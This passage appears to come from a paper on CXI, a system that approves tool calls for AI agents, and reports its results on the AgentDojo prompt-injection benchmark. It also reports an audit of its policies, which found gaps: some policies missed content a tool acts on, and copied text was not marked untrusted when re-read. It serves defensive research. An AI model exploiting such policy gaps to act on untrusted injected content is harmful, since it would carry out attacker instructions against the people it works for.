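In 720 runs on AgentDojo, CXI approved 204 calls, again with no unauthorised call recorded. The runs produced 199 safe completions, but that total combines six test conditions, so it isn't a completion rate for CXI.

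The zeros show that the checks enforced the policies as written, but not that the policies were right, and the paper does not claim that its approval code is complete. Writing the policies also took a lot of care, since the 24 tools in the policy audit had 149 fields to classify. The audit found 18 problems, half of them high severity. Some policies did not cover content that a tool would act on, and others did not mark copied text as untrusted when an agent read it again.
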